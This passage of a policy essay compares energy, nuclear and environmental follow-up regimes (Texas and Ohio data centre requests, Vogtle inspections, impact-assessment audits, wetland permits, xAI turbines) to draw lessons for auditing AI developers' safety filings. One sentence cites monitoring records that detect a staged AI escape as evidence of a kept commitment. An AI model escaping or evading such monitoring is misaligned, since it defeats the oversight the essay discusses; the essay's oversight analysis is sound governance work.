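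An outsider would have struggled to find the fault in any one forecast. None of the older plans contained enough information for the researchers to reproduce its forecast. About three-quarters of the utilities relied on economic and population forecasts from outside organisations, and most of those forecasts were proprietary.

Utilities that sold more of their power to industry generally had larger errors. Some explained that industrial customers often announce plans to open or expand but rarely give warning before they close or shrink. Data centre developers have since created the same problem for utilities on a much larger scale.

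### What the utilities bought

The utilities mostly carried out their plans, at least in total. Carvallo and colleagues estimate that the twelve planned to add about 12 gigawatts (GW) of capacity by 2014 and added about 11, counting only the share of each plant that a utility could rely on at peak times. But between 2007 and 2014 the utilities added more than 8 GW, while their combined peak demand grew by less than 1 GW. Retirements of old plants account for only about a third of that difference.

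In the terms used for AI filings, the utilities would have passed a simple conduct check because they carried out their plan, but they would have failed the forecast check. Customers still had to pay for capacity they turned out not to need. The utilities may have had a good reason to build some of it, since demand could have rebounded faster than they could build.

Many of the utilities had also modelled lower-than-expected demand and found that they should change the amount or timing of their purchases in that case. When demand did turn out lower, their purchases still resembled the original plan. The plans generally did not specify what result would make the utility switch to the alternative. AI safety frameworks have a similar weakness if they describe stronger safeguards without naming the test result that triggers them.

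The match in total capacity also hid differences at individual companies. *Tracking Long-term Utility Planning Assumptions and Procurement Decisions* (Larsen, 2019) reports that the twelve companies bought more wind power and less coal than they had planned, partly because state renewable energy rules changed. When they applied for approval of a purchase, they made little or no reference to the earlier plan.

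Carvallo, Sanstad and Larsen (2019), in *Exploring the relationship between planning and procurement in western U.S. electric utilities*, found that utilities made limited use of information from the planning process when deciding what to buy, and relied heavily on newer information. This is partly sensible, since a utility that bought a coal plant in 2012 because it had planned to in 2004 would have served its customers badly. But if nobody has to explain why a purchase differed from the plan, the regulator cannot tell whether the company made a good adjustment or never took the plan seriously. The researchers leave open whether such detailed long-term plans are worth the effort.

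### How much power data centres use

Data centre developers ask a utility for a grid connection, often years before they need it. The size they request roughly limits how much computing they could do there. Larkfield's 20,000 chips drew 28 megawatts (MW). If Larkfield asked for 280 MW, it could run about 200,000 of the same chips, enough to perform 6.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

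The ceiling is often far above what happens, because developers abandon some projects and use less power than they requested at others. Meter readings from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, show the second effect. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) reports that a group of Texas data centres approved for 2,805 MW had never used more than 1,397 MW, about half. ERCOT (2026) reports a similar share for large customers of all kinds. Those approved to draw 9,042 MW reached individual peaks totalling 4,008 MW in March 2026.

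In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues studied meter readings from 54 Texas data centres, some going back almost six years. On average, a centre's highest use rose for one to two years, then levelled off at 40% to 50% of its approved connection. Its typical daily peak was lower, rising from about 20% to 30% over about five years.

Only six of the 54 centres were large sites built for AI. Most of the others ran ordinary cloud services or mined cryptocurrency, so the averages may be a poor guide to a site that trains models around the clock. Low use also doesn't prove that a developer exaggerated, because the developer may have left room to add chips later.

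The same researchers looked into projects that developers may never build by investigating 40 of the 244 data centre requests in ERCOT's log. They concluded that those 40 included most of the viable projects. Some of the excess requests are duplicates, because a developer can ask for power in several places and build in only one.

An EU regulation adopted in 2024 also requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing demand to report their measured energy use to a European database every year. Larkfield's site would be far above that threshold. The public sees only combined figures. To calculate how many operators comply, the authorities also need an independent list of the centres that must report.

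### Texas discounts the requests, then stops to check them

ERCOT combines utilities' figures for large new customers into a forecast for the whole grid. ERCOT's *2025 LTLF Report* (2025) divides these customers into "contracts," which have a signed agreement and a financial commitment, and "officer letters," which have no signed agreement but have a utility executive's attestation that the request is viable.

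Under a 2023 state law, ERCOT has to accept the officer letters as reasonable. ERCOT's *Long Term Load Forecast Update 2025 2031 and Methodology Changes* (2025) shows the number of projects backed by such letters rising from 92 to 281 in a year. Part of that increase came from better reporting, since 17 utilities answered the second survey, up from seven in the first.

The Texas regulator let ERCOT discount the letters in its 2025 transmission planning. According to ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025), it counted contracts in full but reduced every officer-letter project to 55.4% of its stated size. It then reduced data centres to 49.8% of what was left:

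100 MW × 0.554 × 0.498 ≈ 28 MW

A discount based on past results is easy to calculate and transparent, but it can correct only the total. If one of four 100 MW projects goes ahead, the regulator will have a fairly accurate total but still not know where to build the power line. The discount also assumes that new requests resemble old ones. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that ERCOT based its discount on projects due to start in 2022–2024 and applied it to projects with much later start dates, which have more time to run into problems. Once developers know that ERCOT will cut their figures, they also have a reason to ask for more.

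By April 2026 the unadjusted forecast for 2032 had reached 367,790 MW, compared with the Texas grid's record demand of 85,508 MW, set in August 2023. The Texas Tribune reported that officials agreed the forecast was probably too high. In its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), the grid operator, ERCOT, offered to discount the forecast again using past results, but preferred to count only projects that qualified for "Batch Zero", a one-time study of large customers with stricter entry requirements.

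On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a full verification and audit of data centres seeking grid connections. ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more permission to switch on. In a presentation, ERCOT (2026) describes what it will check.

Developers had supported many of their claims with an attestation, a legal declaration that they met a requirement. The auditors can now ask for the documents behind it:

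| What the developer declared | What ERCOT may ask to see |
|---|---|
| It has ordered equipment with long delivery times | Purchase orders and delivery schedules |
| A customer will use the power | A binding contract, or proof that the developer will use it itself |
| It has hired a builder | The construction contract |
| It has the official approvals its site needs | Orders, permits or resolutions |

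ERCOT can also inspect sites that are due to switch on before April 2027, and developers must disclose substantially similar requests they have made. If ERCOT finds an inconsistency, it must let the developer explain. A project that fails or does not respond loses its place in Batch Zero. ERCOT is due to file its report on 10 December.

These documents can show whether a developer has taken the steps it claims, but not how much power it will eventually use. The audit also doesn't cover projects below 75 MW. In April, Texas had 157 requests from data centres and cryptocurrency mines of between 25 and 75 MW, totalling about 8,766 MW. ERCOT is asking these developers for information in a separate review, but the Batch Zero verification and the pause don't apply to them. Any size threshold, including those for AI compute, gives developers a reason to stay just below it.

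The pause held up seventeen projects, with a planned peak of 6,608 MW, that had completed every other step and needed only ERCOT's permission. Some of their developers may have filed accurate plans and are now waiting because others did not. Checking documents as they arrived would have spread the work out. ERCOT's experience with another filing suggests that many would have needed correction. It had reviewed 290 technical models, which describe how a site will behave on the grid, and only about 18% were acceptable the first time.

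### Ohio asks developers to pay

The utility AEP Ohio received so many requests for power that it stopped accepting new data centres. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) reports that 50 customers wanted a total of 30 GW, roughly three times New York City's peak demand. In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered the company to create special terms for data centres (PUCO, 2025).

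Under the terms that Insurance Journal (2025) describes, a data centre pays each month for at least 85% of the energy it said it would need, even if it uses less. If Larkfield asks for 100 MW and uses 40 MW, it pays for 85 MW. If it had asked for 45 MW, its minimum would have been about 38 MW, so it would have paid only for the 40 MW it used. Developers must also sign 12-year contracts and pay a fee if they leave early.

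New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that requests fell to about 13 GW at 36 sites when developers had to apply formally and pay for a study. They fell again to about 5.7 GW, 19% of the original total, after developers had to make larger financial commitments, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

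AEP says the terms filtered out speculative projects. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association says the utility's first figures were inflated all along. It says the 13 GW figure was also at least 3.3 GW too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. Both sides have money at stake. The association's members pay for the grid, and the association accuses AEP of using high forecasts to drive up payments for generating capacity. The dispute has gone to the Ohio Supreme Court, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*.

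The fall to 19% is strong evidence that most of the original requests were not firm plans. It doesn't show how many were duplicates or speculation, because the terms may also have driven away real projects whose developers could not afford them or found a cheaper state. The 5.7 GW is the amount developers have promised to pay for, and it will take years of meter readings to show how much they use.

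### Nuclear acceptance criteria

American nuclear regulation links plans to outcomes much more closely. Under Part 52 of the federal nuclear regulations, a company can get a single licence to build and operate a reactor. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must carry out, with an acceptance criterion for each. As the company completes each one, it notifies the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and explains how it met the criterion. NRC inspectors examine a sample of the work. The company may not load fuel until the NRC finds that all the criteria are met.

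The licence for Unit 3 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had 398 of these items, including criteria on electrical cables. The design required the builders to keep cables for safety equipment apart from other cables, so that one fault would be less likely to damage both. The company had to inspect the installed cables, because a correct drawing would not show that workers had followed it.

In 2021, NRC inspectors found that some safety cables at Unit 3 were too close to others. They also found that Southern Nuclear, the company responsible for the work, had not promptly identified and recorded some construction faults. The company had to correct the cables before it could show that the unit met the criteria. In August 2022 the NRC found that the unit met all of them, and the company loaded fuel that October. If the NRC had relied on the company's paperwork alone, it might have learned of the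 cable fault much later.

The method is expensive. Companies have to document hundreds of items, and when builders find part of the design impractical, they may need the regulator's approval to change it. Vogtle's two new reactors were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Construction mistakes and the bankruptcy of the main contractor, Westinghouse, caused much of this, so the overrun doesn't measure the cost of the checking.

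The criteria are also limited to checking whether the finished reactor matches the approved design. A reactor could meet all 398 and still be a poor investment because its owners had forecast demand badly.

### Error, exaggeration and inaction

When a plan and its outcome differ, the regulator has to work out why. If Larkfield says it will need 100 MW by 2028 but is using only 40 MW when the date arrives, the gap could come from an honest forecasting error, a strategic overstatement or a failure to act.

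If Larkfield made an honest error, its internal forecasts from the time should also have been 100 MW, and its orders for chips and cooling equipment should have been large enough to use that much power. Its later forecasts should have fallen when its business slowed. The western utilities' errors mostly fit this pattern, although a regulated utility usually earns a return on what it builds and so has some reason to prefer a high forecast.

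If Larkfield overstated its needs, its internal forecast might have been 50 MW, or it might have filed the same project in three states. Ohio's terms expose this well because they make large requests expensive. A regulator can also compare what a company tells different audiences. If Larkfield had told its bank to expect 50 MW, it would have trouble explaining its larger request.

Larkfield's forecast may have been sound, but the company may have failed to act on it, never ordering the equipment or hiring the builder. Texas's auditors are looking for evidence of such inaction before the completion date, while the power can still go to someone else. If they find it, the regulator still has to ask whether the company lost interest or was waiting for a permit.

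The distinction affects the remedy. Fining honest errors would teach companies to file vague forecasts, while accepting every explanation would reward exaggeration.

### What carries over to AI filings

A developer could easily improve its compute plan by adopting Texas's division between signed contracts and letters. It could report separately the chips it has running, those it has paid for and those it only hopes to get. OpenAI's promise of 20% of the compute it had "secured" would have been much easier to check if the company had said which of these it meant.

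AI regulators could also avoid the weak link between plans and purchases by requiring developers to explain, in each new filing, any departures from the last one. If Larkfield announced one training run in January and carried out two by June, it would have to explain the second. For this to be useful, Larkfield would also have to file its assumptions so that an outsider could repeat the calculation.

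A lighter version of the nuclear list would suit safety commitments. Before training a model, Larkfield could specify the evidence that would show it had kept each commitment, such as the outside firm's signed results for the exact version Larkfield will release and records showing that its monitoring detected a staged escape. Larkfield would notify the regulator as it completed each item, and the regulator would inspect a sample. Release is a clear deadline, as fuel loading is at a reactor, but a model that engineers already use internally can do harm before then.

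Ohio's payments would work badly for AI compute. Data centre developers overstate their needs to get a place in the queue, whereas an AI developer close to a legal threshold has a reason to understate its compute. A charge for unused compute would strengthen that incentive. A regulator would do better to accept a range and investigate developers whose actual use repeatedly exceeds the upper limit.

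The comparison between energy planning and AI oversight is weakest on measurement. A utility has a meter at the customer's site, and both the utility and the customer accept its reading for billing. No meter measures how dangerous an AI model is, and a power reading does not show which model is being trained. The western utilities' errors were visible because demand is measured every year. A forecast that a severe accident is unlikely may produce no informative result for a decade.

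Nuclear criteria also depend on a design that doesn't change. Engineers could write the cable separation rule years before builders installed the cables, and it still made sense when inspectors arrived. Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge, however, stopped being informative within a few model generations. A similar list for AI would therefore need a procedure for replacing tests and keeping both the old and new versions on file. Otherwise, developers would spend their time passing tests that no longer matter.

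A utility with a regional monopoly cannot easily leave, and it needs the commission to approve its prices, so the commission can keep asking questions and the company has to answer. AI developers compete with one another, can train models in other countries and do not need a regulator to approve their prices. The EU has some of the same leverage because it can demand documents and fine a company that gives false answers. California has to persuade a court before it can fine a company.

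## What environmental planning shows about promises and follow-up

Inspectors must be satisfied with a nuclear reactor before its owner can load fuel. Most builders who promise to limit environmental damage face no such check. Researchers have gone back to finished projects to see what happened.

In an **environmental impact assessment**, a developer or government agency predicts how a project will affect its surroundings and lists the steps, called mitigations, it will take to reduce the damage. Officials consider the document before approving the project. An AI developer's filings similarly include predictions in the risk assessment and promises in the safety framework.

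These assessments are modeled on an American law, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to consider environmental effects as well as cost and engineering. Agencies must also compare a project with its alternatives, including doing nothing, and publish a draft for comment before the final version. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) would include social effects and risks in an assessment, but they note that many assessments cover little beyond physical and biological effects. This is partly because the legislation does not fully include other effects.

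*Environmental auditing*, a study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, distinguishes compliance audits, which determine whether builders met the conditions of approval, from prediction audits, which determine whether the forecasts were accurate. Compliance audits correspond to the conduct check, and prediction audits to the forecast check.

### How many predictions came true

In *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), Environment Canada's collection of conference papers, Paul Culhane reports an audit of American environmental assessments. His team drew 150 assessments from the 1970s at random, then chose 29 whose projects had gone ahead, including dams, highways, power plants and housing.

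The 29 documents contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter gave a number, 11% predicted no effect, and 65% used only words. Just one forecast stated a numerical probability, so nobody could calculate a Brier score for the rest.

The team then compared 239 forecasts with what happened, using existing records and 120 interviews.

| What happened | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The effect was close to the forecast | 65 | 27% |
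| The effect fell within the range of a vague forecast | 64 | 27% |
| The effect was smaller than forecast | 25 | 10% |
| The effect was larger than forecast | 10 | 4% |
| The forecast was for some effect, but none was clear | 18 | 8% |
| The effect was inconsistent with the forecast | 15 | 6% |
| Other results, such as disputed or complicated cases | 42 | 18% |

Vague predictions are hard to prove wrong. One forecast for an apartment complex in St. Paul, Minnesota, was that local schools had "sufficient capacity" for the new children. Enrolment at the nearest school could have fallen, or doubled from about 300 pupils, without contradicting that forecast.

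The assessment of a housing estate next to a police firing range in Virginia was much bolder. It said there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting the range. In April 1983, a group of military police fired a few dozen stray bullets into houses and gardens. The forecast was as easy to refute as Larkfield's claim about untrained hackers.

The low share of inconsistent forecasts is limited evidence that the forecasts were accurate. Culhane gave forecasts the benefit of the doubt, reasoning that an evaluator has to prove a prediction wrong. The team also had adequate measurements for only 53% of the 239 effects and relied on documents and interviews for most of the others.

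Forecasts about controversial effects did worst, averaging 2.29 on Culhane's four-point scale, compared with 2.80 for the whole sample. A regulator who checks only a random sample of AI forecasts may therefore get too favourable a picture, and should also check the ones that critics dispute.

The interviews revealed only three effects that the assessments had missed entirely, and two of those were minor and beneficial. Omissions can be much more serious. The government's railway surveys of the 1850s, which another paper in the same collection examines, never mentioned that a transcontinental railway might help wipe out nearly all the bison.

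In Britain, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions from 28 projects. The researchers could test only 488 of them, mostly because of missing data, vague wording or effects that depended on timing. They found 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly accurate. The share for all 865 predictions could be anywhere from 44%, if every untestable prediction was wrong, to 88%, if every one was right.

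Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, dealt with vagueness differently, by selecting only predictions that were quantified, important and scientifically testable. Their average accuracy was 44%. This figure measures how close the predictions were on average, not the share that were right, so it isn't comparable with the British figures.

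The predictions in Buckley's study were 33% accurate on average when the damage turned out worse than expected, and 53% accurate when it was as expected or milder. So the largest errors tended to leave people unprepared. The averages alone don't show whether assessors underestimated damage more often than they overestimated it.

### What English housebuilders left out

Promised mitigations are often easier to check than forecasts, because someone can go and look for them. For *Lost Nature*, Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite (2024) visited 42 new housing estates in England in the summer of 2024. Planning permission had required the developers to provide features for wildlife, and the researchers compared the approved plans with what was on the ground. Nobody had done this for so many estates before, according to *Lost nature*, a summary by the RTPI, the planners' professional body.

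The estates covered 291 hectares in five planning authorities. The University of Oxford's *Lost Nature*, a news item about the survey, reports that only 53% of the required features were there. Without the street trees, the share fell to 34%. The University of Sheffield's *New housing developments failing to protect wildlife* gives the shares missing for particular features:

- all of the boxes for insects;
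- 83% of the "hedgehog highways", which are gaps that let hedgehogs move between gardens;
- 75% of the bat boxes, and the same share of the bird boxes.

Five planning authorities are too few to give a reliable national rate. Wild Justice, a group that campaigns for stronger wildlife laws, paid for the survey, but a sceptical housebuilder could check whether a bat box is missing. Residents may have blocked or removed some features after moving in, which is a harder problem because a later survey cannot always distinguish these from features the developer never installed. It also cannot show whether bats used the boxes that were there.

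American mitigations did much better in Culhane's audit. His team rated 22 of the 35 it checked as close to what the agency had promised, and recorded only one case where the agency had not carried out a mitigation. In one harbour near Boston, engineers had promised to limit vibration from underwater blasting because of fuel tanks on the shore. A contractor measured every blast, and only one reading in 36 days of blasting went over the limit, by a trivial amount.

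The two results may differ because of who built the projects as well as how researchers checked them. Many of the American projects belonged to federal agencies, which had to defend their plans in public, whereas private companies built the English estates. But Culhane's team also relied heavily on agency records and on people who knew the projects, while the English researchers inspected the estates themselves. A regulator that relies on an AI developer's records should expect a more favorable result than an inspection would give.

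These promises became more important in spring 2024, when England's Biodiversity Net Gain rule began to require nearly all new housing developments to increase biodiversity. Wild Justice's *Lost Nature* (2025) argues that the policy is being used to justify more building, on the assumption that developers can make up for the ecological harm. That assumption fails if half of the promised features never appear. Most estates in the survey would have received permission before the rule took effect, so the results do not show how well developers are complying with it.

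### Wetlands without reports

The US Army Corps of Engineers issues permits to build on certain wetlands. If builders cannot avoid destroying some wetlands, the Corps can require them to compensate by creating, restoring, improving or preserving wetlands elsewhere. Builders can do this work themselves or pay someone else to do it. A "mitigation bank" improves a large site and sells credits to builders, and public bodies or charities run similar "in-lieu-fee" schemes.

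For *Wetlands Protection* (2005), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 249 files from seven of the Army Corps of Engineers' 38 districts. The auditors looked for progress reports and for evidence that anyone had inspected the work.

| Who did the compensation work | Files | Files that required reports | Of these, files with a report | Share of all files with an inspection |
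|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Permit holders** | 152 | 89 | 21 | 15% |
| **Mitigation banks** | 85 | 60 | 42 | 36% |
| **In-lieu-fee schemes** | 12 | 6 | 5 | 42% |

One permit in Louisiana required its holder to create a 710-acre marsh and report on it every year for five years. The Corps's file contained no reports and no sign of an inspection. The holder may still have created the marsh, but the Corps could not tell from its records. The same was true of thousands of other acres.

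In 1988 GAO criticised the Corps for neglecting inspections, and in 1993 it raised similar concerns. The later record is better. GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2026) reviewed 85 files from three districts and found that most contained at least one progress report. The districts had also inspected nearly all of the mitigation banks whose monitoring had begun.

In 2008, between the two reviews, the government issued a rule that set out what a compensation plan must contain and directed permit holders to use mitigation banks where possible. The rule probably helped, but the reviews do not show how much, because they covered different districts and GAO did not choose either set to represent the whole country. Oversight of permit holders who did their own work was still uneven. Florida's Jacksonville district receives hundreds of reports a year, and officials there said they lacked the capacity to confirm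 that each one had arrived.

GAO also found several files in which the standards for judging a site had changed or disappeared between the original plan and the later progress reports. This resembles the silent revision of AI safety frameworks. Officials sometimes had a good reason, such as a drought that made the original standard unrealistic. One district said it generally recorded these decisions in a memo.

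### Emissions targets that disappeared

Companies can also drop a promise before anyone judges it. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies with targets for cutting carbon emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (9%) missed them, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them. An article by Trellis swaps two of these figures and describes the 633 as failures.

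The Finnish airline Finnair is one example. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when 2020 arrived, the company's financial statements did not mention its target for that year but included new targets for 2025 and 2045.

61% of the companies would have succeeded if the missing targets had all been failures, and 92% if they had all been successes. The data came from CDP, which collects companies' own environmental disclosures, according to an earlier version of the study, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023). The pandemic cut many companies' emissions in 2020, which may have helped them meet their targets, and some targets may have been easy to meet.

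Announcing an emissions target improved a company's media coverage and its environmental, social and governance ratings, according to Altiorem's *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, a summary of the research. Missing one had few consequences. The media reported on only three of the 88 companies that failed, and the researchers found no significant effect on share prices, shareholder proposals or environmental scores.

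One reason is that the media were more likely to report a result the company had disclosed than to investigate independently, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*. This gives a company little reason to announce a failure.

OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute could end the same way in July 2027. A regulator could prevent this by keeping its own list of dated promises and asking the company for a result on each date, even if the company has stopped mentioning the promise.

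### xAI's gas turbines

The power supply of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, offers one of the clearest examples of outsiders comparing permits with what is on site. xAI runs two large computing sites, Colossus 1 in South Memphis, Tennessee, and Colossus 2 a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi. Both have used gas turbines to generate electricity.

International Business Times Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines* reports that xAI began running Colossus 1 in June 2024 with as many as 35 turbines that had no air pollution permits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the civil rights organisation NAACP. In June 2025, the centre gave formal notice that it intended to sue. xAI then removed the unpermitted turbines from that site, but others appeared in Southaven.

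In February 2026, Simon (2026) published aerial images of the Southaven turbines, including thermal ones, in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*. A photograph or a delivery record shows how many turbines a company has, while a thermal image can also show which ones were running when it was taken, because running turbines are hot. The journalists compared the images with federal air pollution rules and concluded that xAI was breaking them.

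Mississippi's regulators gave xAI a permit for 41 permanent turbines in March. In April, the NAACP sued over 27 others that it said were running without a permit. By July, the company had installed 59 turbines without permits, according to regulators' emails described in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). The March permit covered only the turbines xAI had applied for, so no one could have learned about these 59 by reading it.

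xAI denies wrongdoing. International Business Times UK's *NAACP Slams Elon Musk's xAI Data Center As A 'Potential Death Sentence'* reports that the company asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit. It argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue and that turning off the turbines would force it to shut down computing that the US government uses. The federal Justice Department also asked the court to dismiss the case, on the grounds that penalties and an order to stop could harm national security and the economy.

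By 1 November, a judge had ruled that xAI must face the NAACP's lawsuit over data center pollution (Chen, 2026, *Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution*). The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that xAI broke the law.

The missing permits also leave gaps in the evidence about pollution. Earthjustice, another legal group in the case, estimates that the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. This figure is for potential emissions, not measured ones, and comes from one side of a lawsuit. If xAI had obtained a permit first, regulators would have had emission limits to compare with measurements.

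The drone images made it possible to check, without the company's help, whether it had declared all its turbines. AI regulators will rarely have such an easy check, because a camera can't reveal an undeclared model running on the electricity those turbines produce.

### Why follow-up fails

A regulator usually has the most influence over a builder just before approval. A permit holder who compensates for a lost wetland does the work after the Corps has issued the permit, when they may have little further need of its goodwill. GAO's 2005 review found that the seven districts had taken no enforcement action over issued permits in fiscal year 2003. Officials preferred to negotiate, which they said usually worked and took less time.

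Mitigation banks show how a regulator can keep its influence. A bank earns money by selling credits, so it needs the Corps' cooperation for years. In July 2016, inspectors in the Jacksonville district found too many invasive plants at one bank and stopped all its credit sales. The bank produced a plan and started removing the plants, and the Corps let sales resume after another inspection in December.

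AI developers also come back regularly, because they release new models every few months. A regulator could require each transparency report to account for the promises in the previous one. If Larkfield had promised to repeat a test after releasing its June model, it would have to report the result with its next one. SB 53 does not let California hold back a release, so the state would have less influence over a developer than the Corps has over a bank, but a missing result would at least be visible.

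Money is another obstacle. The Corps' guidance described inspections as essential but classed them as low priority, and officials told GAO that spending too much time on such work could reduce a district's budget. Fines did not help district budgets because the money went to the Treasury. The 2008 rule partly addresses this by requiring those responsible for a project to set aside funds, for example in a bond or an escrow account, in case they fail to finish the work. Larkfield could similarly pay for later tests of its model before release, when it has the most reason to agree. The amount would need an explanation, since GAO found in 2026 that some wetland files gave a total without showing the calculation.

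Even a well-funded inspector needs specific requirements to check. Some of the Corps' permits did not say what work the holder had to do or by when, so officials had no legal remedy when the holder did nothing. A document released by Australia's Productivity Commission describes a related problem with national environmental approvals. An audit of 26 approvals found that 23 lacked a required record of the environmental result the government wanted and how the conditions would achieve it. An inspector could still check whether the conditions were met, but would not know what result they were meant to achieve.

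Finally, nobody may be responsible for making the comparison. Culhane concluded from gaps in the records that American agencies did not know enough about the consequences of their own projects to improve the next forecast. In England, a campaign group had to pay to find out what was on 42 estates that planning authorities had approved. Canada tried to assign the task by law in 1992. *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA* explains that anyone designing a follow-up programme under that law had to consider verifying the predictions and measuring how well the mitigations worked. That duty is weaker than a requirement to publish the result.

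California's AI law, SB 53, has the same gap. It divides the work among several state bodies and does not clearly make any of them responsible for comparing a company's predictions with what happened. In the EU, the AI Office receives both the plans and the incident reports, so it is better placed to make that comparison.

### Whether assessment helps when the forecasts are wrong

Many supporters of impact assessment do not judge it mainly by its forecasts. Culhane describes three ways the American law might improve decisions: by making them more scientifically precise, by bringing environmentally minded staff into agencies that had none, or by exposing the agencies' plans to outsiders. Only the first depends heavily on accurate numbers.

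Culhane defends a vague forecast that schools in St. Paul had room for more children. Enrolment was falling, so the forecast was sensible, and a precise number would not have improved the decision. Peter Duinker takes the opposite view in the same collection, arguing in his paper's title that quantitative and wrong forecasts are better than "qualitative and untestable" ones. Culhane's position is stronger for a single decision in which the exact number hardly matters, but Duinker's is stronger if officials will make many similar decisions, because they can learn from a measured error. AI developers assess similar dangers in one model after another, which favours Duinker's position.

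An assessment can also help by drawing attention to a problem, even if it misjudges the problem's size. In six projects in Western Australia, managers responded to many effects whether or not anyone had predicted them accurately, and in some cases their work prevented the damage. An auditor who checked only the predictions would count some of these successes as errors.

To test the defence, a regulator would need to know what the assessment changed. Larkfield could show that its staff had planned to release a model with no limits on hacking requests and added limits after the risk assessment. Dated drafts and meeting notes would be good evidence. If the plan was the same before and after, the assessment may have confirmed a good plan, or Larkfield may have written the assessment only to satisfy the law.

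The defence covers predictions but not promises. A housebuilder who thought carefully about bats but didn't install the required bat boxes has still left the bats without a roost and broken a condition of the planning permission.
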